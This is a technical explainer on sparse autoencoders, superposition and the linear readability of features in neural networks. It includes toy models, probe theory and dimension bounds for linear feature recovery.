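# Reconstruction Loss in Sparse Autoencoders and the Linear Readability of Features

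## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. The larger network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. The autoencoder approximates each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set, and it is trained to keep that sum close to the original list. The reconstruction loss is the part of the training objective that measures the remaining difference, and almost everyone uses squared error for it.

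### Activations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, called the layer's *activation* for that input. In many layers, each coordinate of $x$ is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Interpreting an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

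The alternative unit is the *feature*, a property of the input that the network supposedly represents. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give plain examples: the text is a question, it has positive sentiment, it is about dogs, it should continue with a number. Each feature has an amplitude, which is zero when the property is absent. On the usual picture each feature also has its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space of activations, and the activation is the sum of those directions, weighted by the amplitudes. With $F$ features,

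$$x = b_1\varphi_1 + b_2\varphi_2 + \dots + b_F\varphi_F = \Phi b.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the $d \times F$ *feature matrix*, whose column $\varphi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The list of amplitudes $b$ is the *sparse code*. On any one input, almost all of its entries are zero, and $k$ is the number of nonzero entries. Only the step from $b$ to $x$ is linear. Computing an amplitude, such as one for whether a text is about dogs, may take a great deal of nonlinear computation in earlier layers.

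The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Some of the early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This well-known evidence was patchy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on the original kind of analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis is also ambiguous. It can mean that activations are weighted sums of feature directions, or that a linear rule can recover each feature's amplitude from the sum. The first claim can be true without the second, and Garg and colleagues treat them separately.

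### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A language model plausibly needs many more features than that, so $F$ is greater than $d$ and some directions have to overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from polysemanticity with an example. If two features are stored along two perpendicular neuron axes and their directions are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and do not overlap.

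Overlap has a cost. Suppose the directions have length one, and someone estimates the amplitude of feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto $\varphi_i$:

$$\varphi_i^\top x = b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\varphi_i^\top \varphi_j)\, b_j.$$

The first term is the amplitude we want. The second is *interference*, and only active features contribute to it. In a high-dimensional space, the overlaps $\varphi_i^\top\varphi_j$ can all be small even when $F$ is far larger than $d$. If few features are active at once, the sum also has few terms, so the total interference can stay small.

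In the smallest case of superposition, Shi and colleagues put two features into a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that $x = b_1 - b_2$. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, estimates $b_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $b_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. These estimates are exactly right unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both estimates are zero. At $p = 0.05$ that happens on one input in 400. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is $2p^2 = 0.005$, compared with $p = 0.05$ for storing one feature perfectly and guessing zero for the other.

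Without the ReLU, the best linear estimate from $x$ explains only half of the variance of $b_1$, however rare the features become. So a decoder with a ReLU can recover $b_1$ almost perfectly from the same activation that a linear decoder reads badly.

Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, behave similarly. If one feature is active with amplitude $t$, the projections onto the other two directions are both $-t/2$, and a ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are active at equal strength, their contributions sum to zero, and no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

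### The toy models of 2022

These arrangements were not invented for the textbook. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks arrive at them through ordinary training. The experimenters generated synthetic sparse codes: each amplitude was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the $F$ amplitudes into $d$ numbers and then get them back,

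$$x = \Phi b, \qquad \hat b = \text{ReLU}(\Phi^\top x + c),$$

with $\Phi$ and the bias vector $c$ learned by gradient descent. The loss was the squared error of each amplitude, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenters had assigned to the feature: $\sum_i I_i (b_i - \hat b_i)^2$.

Given five dimensions and 20 features that were nearly always active, the network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it also stored others, first as opposite pairs like the one above and later in more complex shapes. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition, however sparse the features were. It behaved like principal component analysis, the standard linear method for compressing data, and kept only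 as many features as it had dimensions.

The reason is that inputs with a single active feature dominate the expected loss. If 20 features are each active 1% of the time, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 16.5% have exactly one, and under 2% have two or more. On the single-feature inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well. Overlap between features therefore adds to the loss only on the rare inputs where several are active.

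Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and some of the tidier geometry may be peculiar to the toy setting. The experiment did establish that superposition occurs in trained networks under fairly natural conditions, and it gave later work a setting in which the true features are known.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The experimenter can look up $\Phi$ in a toy model, but in a language model both $\Phi$ and $b$ are unknown and have to be estimated from a large supply of activations $x$. This problem is called *dictionary learning*. Even when $\Phi$ is known, solving exactly for the sparsest $b$ that produces a particular $x$ is NP-hard.

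Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but chose the sparse autoencoder, a cruder method, partly because it can handle billions of activations. Their other reason was that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an autoencoder has roughly the computing power of one of the model's layers.

The autoencoder processes an activation in three steps. It first subtracts a learned bias $c$. An *encoder* matrix $E$ then maps the result to $n$ numbers, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero:

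$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(E(x - c) + e\big).$$

The entries of $z$ are the *latents*, each one a candidate feature, and $e$ is a second bias that acts as a threshold for each latent. Finally a *decoder* matrix $D$ turns the latents back into an activation:

$$\hat x = Dz + c.$$

The columns of $D$ form the *dictionary*, with one direction per latent. If training has gone well, $D$ approximates $\Phi$ and $z$ approximates $b$. The encoder estimates the sparse code in a single pass, without a search for each new input, which is called *amortised inference*.

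Training adjusts $E$, $D$ and the biases to minimise, on average over the activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared errors over the $d$ coordinates. The second is the sparsity term, or L1 penalty. Ideally it would count the nonzero latents, but the gradient of a count is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' absolute values instead.

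The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the sparsity term counts relative to the reconstruction term. In runs on a one-layer transformer reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of nonzero latents per input, known as L0, from about 100 to 20. It also raised the normalised squared error from 0.03 to 0.13.

The L1 penalty also has a side effect. It makes every active latent a little too small, since shrinking one always saves some penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid it with a different activation function, TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the others to zero:

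$$z = \text{TopK}\big(E(x - c)\big).$$

Sparsity is now built in, and the main loss is the squared error alone. A third option, JumpReLU, leaves a latent unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used JumpReLU for a public collection of autoencoders covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

Autoencoder sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The experiments in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are more typical of current research, with 16,384 or 65,536 latents and a target of 80 or 160 active on each input. The goals behind the method have become somewhat less ambitious. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team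 priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on fully decomposing models into components.

### Why decoder columns have unit length

Most implementations hold every column of $D$ to length one, because otherwise training can shrink the L1 penalty without making any latent sparser. For example, dividing one latent's encoder weights and bias by ten and multiplying its decoder column by ten cuts that latent's penalty by 90% but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this rescaling across the latents drives the total penalty toward zero. Fixing the column length prevents this and also gives the latents a common scale, since the value of a latent is then the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

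Anthropic's 2024 recipe provides the same protection by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its column, which leaves the column lengths unconstrained. After training, rescaling the columns to length one, and the encoder to match, does not change the predictions. TopK has no L1 penalty that rescaling could lower, so the length constraint is optional. Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

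A latent's encoder direction need not match its decoder column, and in practice the two differ. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean identical directions). Nanda explains that the decoder column has to approximate the feature's direction, while the encoder has to detect the feature with as little interference as possible from similar ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this in three latents for different kinds of base64 text (data written as strings of characters), whose decoder columns were close together while their encoder directions were further apart.

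### Linear probes

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without labels. When the property of interest is known in advance, researchers commonly use a *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a single yes-or-no property, the researcher keeps the network fixed, collects activations from inputs with and without the property, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $a$ so that $w^\top x + a$ is positive when the property is present and negative when it is not. Alain and Bengio placed probes at many points in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the last layer.

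*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B.

A poor score is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75%, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, so the information was linearly readable under a different description of the feature. In the example with two features in one dimension, a poor score has a different cause. Both features are present and a ReLU recovers them, but a purely linear estimate can explain at most half the variance.

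Each latent of a ReLU autoencoder works much like a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and it is active when the result is positive. So the autoencoder can detect a feature cleanly only where a linear rule with a threshold can.

### Squared error as a choice

Researchers have often changed the activation function and sparsity term in sparse autoencoders, but have changed the reconstruction term much less often. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and gives squared error plus a sparsity term as the common objective. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) has a new activation function and penalty but still uses squared error. The Qwen3 autoencoders in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also use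 squared error.

Squaring determines how much a few large errors count relative to many small ones. An error of 1 in one coordinate adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 in each of a hundred coordinates. If the loss summed fourth powers instead, the single large error would add a hundred times as much as the hundred small ones together.

The same trade-off applies to interference. Elhage and colleagues note in an aside that interference in their linear model is a sum of squared overlaps between feature directions, whereas compressed sensing theory, which studies how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, uses the largest overlap. This difference matters for a threshold rule because one large overlap can trigger a false detection that many tiny ones would not.

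The loss acts on different things in the two settings. In the toy models, it compares feature amplitudes and shapes the feature matrix of the network under study. In a sparse autoencoder, it compares the coordinates of activations from a finished network, so it can change the dictionary and the encoder but not the network's own features. Squared error is a choice in both settings. How would a different loss affect which features a linear rule can read, and how many can be active together before the rule fails?

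## What it means for a feature to be linearly readable

Whether a feature is linearly readable depends on what the linear rule must do. The rule may have to estimate the feature's amplitude or only detect whether the feature is active, and it may have to work on every input or only on most. A feature can be readable from the same activations by one of these standards but not by another.

### Representation and accessibility

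Linear representation concerns how features go into an activation: there is a feature matrix $\Phi$ with $x = \Phi b$ on every input. Linear accessibility concerns getting them back out. Garg and colleagues define it for a set $S$ of inputs and an error tolerance $\epsilon$. Feature $i$ is linearly accessible on $S$ if there is a single vector $r_i$, its *probe vector*, such that

$$|r_i^\top x - b_i| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every input in } S.$$

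Usually $S$ contains every input with at most $k$ active features and amplitudes between −1 and 1. The probe vector must be the same for every input.

If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, then adding a multiple of $\varphi_i$ to an activation raises the amplitude of feature $i$, which is the idea behind steering a model. Linear probes rely on accessibility, and so does the network's next layer, because each neuron there starts by computing a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues treated accessibility as a consequence of the weighted-sum structure, writing that linear representations "make features 'linearly accessible.'"

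Linear probes can read features exactly if the feature directions are linearly independent, even if they overlap. Suppose "cat" has direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ has dot product 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction, so it reads "cat" exactly. Similarly, $(0, 1.25)$ reads "happy" exactly. A probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

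Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from many nearly perpendicular vectors, using each one as both the direction and the probe vector of a feature. Then they add one long vector to all the directions, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probe vectors. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, the cosine similarity is about 0.9 between any two feature directions, but only about 0.1 between a feature's direction and its own probe vector. The readout still works if there are enough dimensions. So a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions for a latent can differ without either being wrong. This geometry requires long vectors, though. If every vector has length one and $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, each probe vector has to converge to its feature's direction.

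When there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions can't be linearly independent. If $R$ is the matrix whose rows are the probe vectors, exact readout of arbitrary amplitudes would require $R\Phi$ to be the $F \times F$ identity matrix, but $R\Phi$ has rank at most $d < F$. The features can therefore be read linearly only approximately, and only on a restricted set of inputs, such as sparse ones.

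### A straight boundary that bends

Sparsity doesn't always keep a rule linear after projection into fewer dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by asking whether $b_1$ is greater than 0.5. A flat boundary separates yes from no in the space of sparse codes, but it can bend after projection. The paper's smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once and amplitudes between 0 and 1.

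The bend is easy to calculate if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$\varphi_1 = (1, 0), \quad \varphi_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad \varphi_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}).$$

An activation on the boundary is $0.5\varphi_1$ plus some amount of either $\varphi_2$ or $\varphi_3$. The boundary is therefore a V with its tip at $(0.5, 0)$.

No straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases. The codes $(0.6, 1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 1)$ are both yes cases, and their activations are about $(0.1, 0.87)$ and $(0.1, -0.87)$. A linear rule that is positive at both points is also positive halfway between them, at $(0.1, 0)$. The code $(0.1, 0, 0)$ has that activation but is a no case, so the rule misclassifies it.

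The average of the two yes codes, $(0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$, gives the same activation because the three directions sum to zero. The sparsity condition excludes this average because it has three active features. When at most two features are active, a nonlinear rule gives the exact answer. It computes $\tfrac23\varphi_i^\top x$ for each feature, then subtracts the smallest of the three results from all of them. For the activation $(0.1, 0.87)$, this returns $(0.6, 1, 0)$.

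A linear probe can also classify every training input correctly even though the true boundary bends. Suppose the training data pairs feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3, the kind of split Barin-Pacela and colleagues use in their experiments. The probe must detect when feature 1's amplitude is above 0.5. The weighted sum $x_1 + 0.577x_2$ of the activation's coordinates equals $b_1 - b_3$, where $b_i$ is the amplitude of feature $i$, so the rule "greater than 0.5" is right on all the training inputs. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, with amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same rule misses three quarters of the cases it should detect.

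### Amplitude, presence and the whole code

Researchers who ask whether a feature is recoverable may have any of three goals in mind. One is to estimate its amplitude with a linear readout. Garg and colleagues measure success by the largest error on any input in $S$. Another common measure is the average squared error, expressed as

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error for feature } i}{\text{variance of feature } i}.$$

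A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the feature's mean scores 0.

*Affine detection* requires only a vector $r_i$ and a threshold $\theta_i$ such that $r_i^\top x > \theta_i$ when the feature is active and $r_i^\top x < \theta_i$ when it is not. The readout $r_i^\top x$ need not approximate the feature's value. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) formulates this for features that are either 0 or 1. Graded features also need a minimum active amplitude, because a feature with near-zero amplitude produces almost the same activation as an absent one.

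A ReLU after the readout doesn't help with detection. Garg and colleagues point out that an increasing function preserves the order of its inputs, so if some threshold separates the cases after the function, another threshold separates them before it. TopK is slightly different because it compares latents with one another, so its effective threshold varies between inputs, but it still ranks each latent by a single linear readout. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, therefore classifies both ReLU and TopK autoencoders as linear decoders.

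The most demanding goal is to recover the whole sparse code, and nonlinear methods have an advantage at this. Basis pursuit, a standard method from compressed sensing, finds the code $b'$ with the smallest sum of absolute amplitudes among all codes that satisfy $\Phi b' = x$. For a suitable $\Phi$, this is exactly the original code, and the method needs fewer dimensions than a linear readout when many features are active. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, and $\Phi$ must be known.

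More powerful probes also provide weaker evidence about the network. Lee and colleagues describe the concern that a high-capacity probe learns the task itself rather than revealing structure already in the activations. This concern applies less to linear probes. Researchers use control tasks to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from its own capacity.

### Detection with room to spare

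For features that are either on or off, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a definition that combines amplitude estimation with detection. Features are *ε-linearly represented* if there is a matrix $R$ with rows $r_1, \dots, r_F$ such that

$$|r_i^\top x - b_i| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ and every input}.$$

Each readout may include a constant. If $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, thresholding each readout at 0.5 detects every feature, and a smaller $\epsilon$ leaves a wider gap between the readout's on and off values.

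The gap matters if a later layer computes with the features. Suppose two readouts each lie between 0 and 0.49 when their feature is off, and between 0.5 and 1 when it is on. Both features are perfectly detectable, but a neuron that adds the readouts to test whether *both* are on could get 1.0 when they are and 1.49 when only one is. If both features are ε-linearly represented with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sum is above 1.8 when both are on and below 1.2 otherwise, so the test works.

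The problem extends beyond adding the readouts. Hänni and colleagues prove that when features are merely separable, there may be no layer of neurons that makes "both on" separable too. They distinguish both definitions from a looser criterion that they attribute to the toy-model work of Elhage and colleagues. Under that criterion, a ReLU follows the readout and only the *expected* error has to be small, so large errors are acceptable if they are rare enough.

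### Why a linear readout explains so little variance

When amplitude is the goal and average squared error the measure, superposition imposes a severe limit. Assume that the $F$ features are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, and subtract the means so that constants drop out. Any linear estimate of the amplitudes has the form

$$\hat b = Rx = R\Phi b = Mb,$$

and its expected squared error, summed over features, is $\sigma^2\lVert M - I\rVert_F^2$, where the norm sums the squares of all the matrix's entries. The matrix $M$ has rank at most $d$. The identity has $F$ singular values equal to 1, and a matrix of rank $d$ can match at most $d$ of them. The error is therefore at least $\sigma^2(F - d)$, a bound that Shi and colleagues give for any linear readout. The total variance is $\sigma^2F$, so the largest fraction that a linear readout can explain is

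$$1 - \frac{F - d}{F} = \frac{d}{F}.$$

This limit is one half for two features in one dimension, as in the earlier example, and about 6% for 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions.

The fraction for a single feature is its *leverage*,

$$h_i = \varphi_i^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\varphi_i,$$

a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the further the feature's direction stands apart from the others. Borobia and colleagues use the fact that leverages always sum to $d$, provided the directions span the activation space. Rearranging the directions can therefore help one feature only at the expense of others. An average of 6% could mean that 4,096 features are perfectly readable and the rest are not readable at all, or that every feature gets 6%.

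Sparsity doesn't appear in the result, even though rarer features interfere less often. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, the variance of the interference and the variance of the feature itself both fall by roughly a factor of ten. $R^2$ depends on the ratio of the two, so it stays about the same.

Correlations between features affect how well a linear readout can recover them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The networks could use related words to help reconstruct one another. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If the features vary along only $d$ independent directions, a linear readout can recover all of them, however large $F$ is. Real text meets this condition only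 approximately, so $d/F$ is better treated as a benchmark for unrelated features than as a prediction for language models.

Readability that depends on correlation is also less reliable. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the usual co-occurrence is missing, so a readout that relies on it would be wrong.

### Why detection can still succeed

A readout that scores only 6% may still detect features very well. Suppose 65,536 features, each with leverage 1/16, share 4,096 dimensions, and 80 are active at a time with amplitude 1. The readout with the lowest squared error returns only 1/16 of a feature's amplitude when the feature is active. Each feature is off on 99.9% of inputs, so keeping interference small on those inputs reduces the total squared error more than reading the feature accurately on the few inputs where it is active.

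Multiplying the readout by 16 makes an active feature read as 1 plus interference and an inactive one as interference alone. If the overlaps between features behave like random numbers, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.135. A threshold of 0.6 is more than four standard deviations above the typical reading of an inactive feature and about three below that of an active one. If the interference is also normally distributed, this threshold produces an average of about 0.3 false detections and 0.1 missed features per input, with 80 of the 65,536 features active.

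The rescaled readout has a very poor $R^2$ of −14, because its interference has 15 times the variance of the feature. If we replace each reading with 1 when it is above the threshold and 0 when it is below, $R^2$ rises to over 99%. The direction of the readout is the same throughout. Rescaling doesn't affect detection, and thresholding removes most of the interference.

According to Vompa, a threshold works only if every inactive feature has a lower reading than every active one. For random directions and one fixed set of active features, this can hold with high probability. Garg and colleagues ask for a guarantee that covers every sparse combination at once, including those in which many small overlaps have the same sign and so add up. The calculation with 80 active features does not provide that guarantee.

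Detection can also fail when the score is 6%. Borobia and colleagues consider a feature matrix made of 16 copies of the same 4,096 perpendicular directions. Every feature again has leverage 1/16, and the best linear readout again explains 6% of its variance. Because 16 features share each direction, no rule can identify which of them is active.

### Three places where a loss acts

The loss that trains a network shapes the feature matrix $\Phi$, so it can change whether features are linearly readable. Borobia and colleagues replace squared errors with fourth powers in the training loss of small networks and find a large effect on $\Phi$. In a language model, the loss that shapes $\Phi$ is mainly the text-prediction loss.

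An autoencoder's loss leaves the activations $x$ as they are, so any linear rule that reads a feature from $x$ works equally well whichever loss the researcher chooses. What the loss does affect is the dictionary, and so which directions researchers end up calling features. Reconstruction alone doesn't settle that choice. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, for any invertible $F \times F$ matrix $A$,

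$$\Phi b = (\Phi A)(A^{-1}b),$$

so different directions with different amplitudes can account for exactly the same activations. Sparsity narrows the options, and the training objective determines which of the remaining errors are worth avoiding.

The loss also affects what survives in the reconstruction $\hat x$. A linear rule $w$ applied to the reconstruction gives

$$w^\top\hat x = w^\top x - w^\top(x - \hat x),$$

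so it loses whatever part of the signal ended up in the error. Consider a feature with a direction of length one that is active on one input in 10,000, with amplitude 1. Leaving it out entirely adds only about 0.0001 to the average squared error. A probe on $x$ could still read the feature, while a probe on $\hat x$ might find nothing.

The latents $z$ are a nonlinear function of $x$, so they can make features linearly readable without adding information. In the example with two features in one dimension, no linear rule reads the features well from $x$, but when co-activation is rare, linear rules can read both almost perfectly from the latents $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. A comparison of autoencoder losses therefore has to specify whether the probe's input is $x$, $\hat x$ or $z$.

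Finally, a probe has its own loss, which determines only the readout's weights and constant. Squared error fits the readout to the feature's amplitude and, for a rare feature, favours the heavily shrunken readout described above. Logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, fits it to detect whether the feature is present. Neither is certain to produce the best linear rule from limited data. In some of the small networks studied by Borobia and colleagues, the fitted probe performed worse than the network's own decoder, even though the probe could have used the same rule. A low probe score can therefore result from poor fitting even when a good linear rule exists.

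## How sparse features must be for linear readout to work

Every active feature adds a little interference to the readout of every other feature, so a linear readout works only when few features are active at once. The number that can be active depends on the number of dimensions and on whether the readout must be correct for almost all inputs or for every possible input.

### Counting false detections

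Suppose that 65,536 features have random directions of length one in a space of 4,096 dimensions. These sizes match a public autoencoder for the language model Qwen3-8B that Borobia and colleagues analysed, which has 50 latents active on each input. Suppose also that $k$ features are active with amplitude 1, and that the readout of feature $i$ is the projection $\varphi_i^\top x$.

The overlap between two random directions averages zero. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so the overlap has variance $1/d$. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 here.

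The interference on an inactive feature is a sum of $k$ such overlaps. They are independent, so their variances add, and the interference has standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$. In a space this large its distribution is close to normal. With a threshold of 1/2, the expected number of false detections on one input is therefore about

$$(F - k)\; Q\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{d/k}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. A missed feature is one whose interference, which comes from the other $k-1$ active features, falls below −1/2.

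| Active features $k$ | Standard deviation of interference | False detections per input | Missed features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.0005 | under 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.2 | under 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2.1 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 0.177 | 153 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 1,485 | 5.8 |

Increasing the number of active features from 32 to 64 raises the standard deviation by only about 40%, but it raises false detections from one per 2,000 inputs to two per input. With 256 active features, the readout still detects about 250 of them, but six in seven of its detections are false.

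The total number of features, $F$, matters much less than $k$. Doubling $F$ while holding $k$ at 32 doubles the false detections, to one in every 1,000 inputs, whereas doubling $k$ multiplies them by about 4,000.

Raising the threshold above 1/2 usually removes more errors than it adds, because inactive features greatly outnumber active ones. With 256 active features, a threshold of 0.75 cuts the false detections from about 1,500 to 88, but misses about 40 active features instead of 6. Borobia and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with 65,536 random directions in 256 dimensions. The largest number of active features that the readout could recover without error in at least 95% of trials was 1 with a threshold of 0.4, 2 with 0.5, and 4 with 0.6. The formula is consistent with their result at 0.5, since it gives 0.0005 false detections per input for two active features and 0.13 for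 three.

Interference depends on the amplitudes of the active features as well as their number. Vompa shows that if the active features have amplitudes $b_j$, the variance of the interference is $\sum_j b_j^2/d$. One feature with amplitude 10 therefore interferes as much as 100 features with amplitude 1, so an input with few active features can still be hard to read if one of them is very strong.

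### What nonlinear recovery needs

Compressed sensing provides a baseline, because it answers the same question without requiring the readout to be linear. Garg and colleagues restate its central theorem, which dates from 2006. For some feature matrix with

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{F}{k}\right)$$

dimensions, basis pursuit recovers every code with at most $k$ active features exactly. The $O$ means "at most a constant times", and the theorem as stated leaves the constant open.

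The number of dimensions has to be large enough to keep sparse codes apart. If two different codes with $k$ active features gave the same activation, no method could tell them apart. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so $\Phi$ must not send any nonzero vector of that kind to zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the usual sufficient condition, the *restricted isometry property*. It requires that

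$$(1-\delta)\lVert h\rVert^2 \le \lVert \Phi h\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert h\rVert^2$$

for every vector $h$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so that $\Phi$ roughly preserves the lengths of all of them.

A random matrix roughly preserves the length of any one vector, with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially with $d$. It has to do this for every choice of active features at once. There are roughly $(F/k)^k$ ways to choose $k$ features out of $F$, so the total probability of failure is small when $d$ is on the order of the logarithm of that number, $k\log(F/k)$. If $\delta$ is below $\sqrt2 - 1$, about 0.41, a small disturbance of the activation also causes only a small error in the recovered code.

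This guarantee covers every combination of active features, and the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from the logarithm. Basis pursuit can achieve this because it solves for all the amplitudes together, finding a set that reproduces the activation. A linear readout estimates each amplitude without identifying which other features are active, so it cannot subtract their interference.

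### A linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are necessary if every feature has to be linearly accessible, with an error below $\epsilon$, on every input with at most $k$ active features. They prove that a number of dimensions of order

$$k^2 \log F$$

is enough, and that no feature matrix and no choice of probe vectors can manage with fewer than the order of

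$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{F}{k}.$$

The constants depend on $\epsilon$. Apart from logarithms, the requirement is quadratic in the number of active features.

The proof that $k^2\log F$ dimensions are enough uses a random construction. Fill $\Phi$ with random entries of $+1/\sqrt d$ and $-1/\sqrt d$, so that every column has length one, and use each column as its own probe vector. The overlap of a given pair of columns exceeds $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $F^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $F^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$, which is less than 1 once $d$ is above $4\ln F/\mu^2$. At that point a matrix with all overlaps at most $\mu$ must exist. With $k$ active features the interference is then at most $k\mu$, and setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ gives the requirement

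$$d > \frac{4k^2\ln F}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The proof of the lower bound has to rule out every possible arrangement, including those in which probe vectors and feature directions differ. It works with the matrix $M = R\Phi$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the response of feature $i$'s readout to feature $j$. The diagonal entries must be within $\epsilon$ of 1, and the rank of $M$ is at most $d$. The argument then runs as follows:

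1. A 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon limits how close a low-rank matrix can come to the identity. If an $n \times n$ matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than $\eta$, its rank is at least of order $\log n / (\eta^2 \log(1/\eta))$.
2. Take $\eta$ to be about $\epsilon/k$, and suppose that $d$ is smaller than the claimed bound. The theorem then applies to the part of $M$ that belongs to any group of about $F/4k$ features. Every such group must contain two features where the readout of one responds to the other by more than $\epsilon/k$.
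3. Draw a graph with one node per feature and an edge for each interfering pair. Every large group of nodes contains an edge, and by Turán's theorem such a graph must have many edges in total. Some readout therefore responds too strongly to at least $2k$ other features.
4. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. Activate those $k$ features together at amplitude 1, and the interference exceeds $k \cdot \epsilon/k = \epsilon$, so the readout fails on that input.

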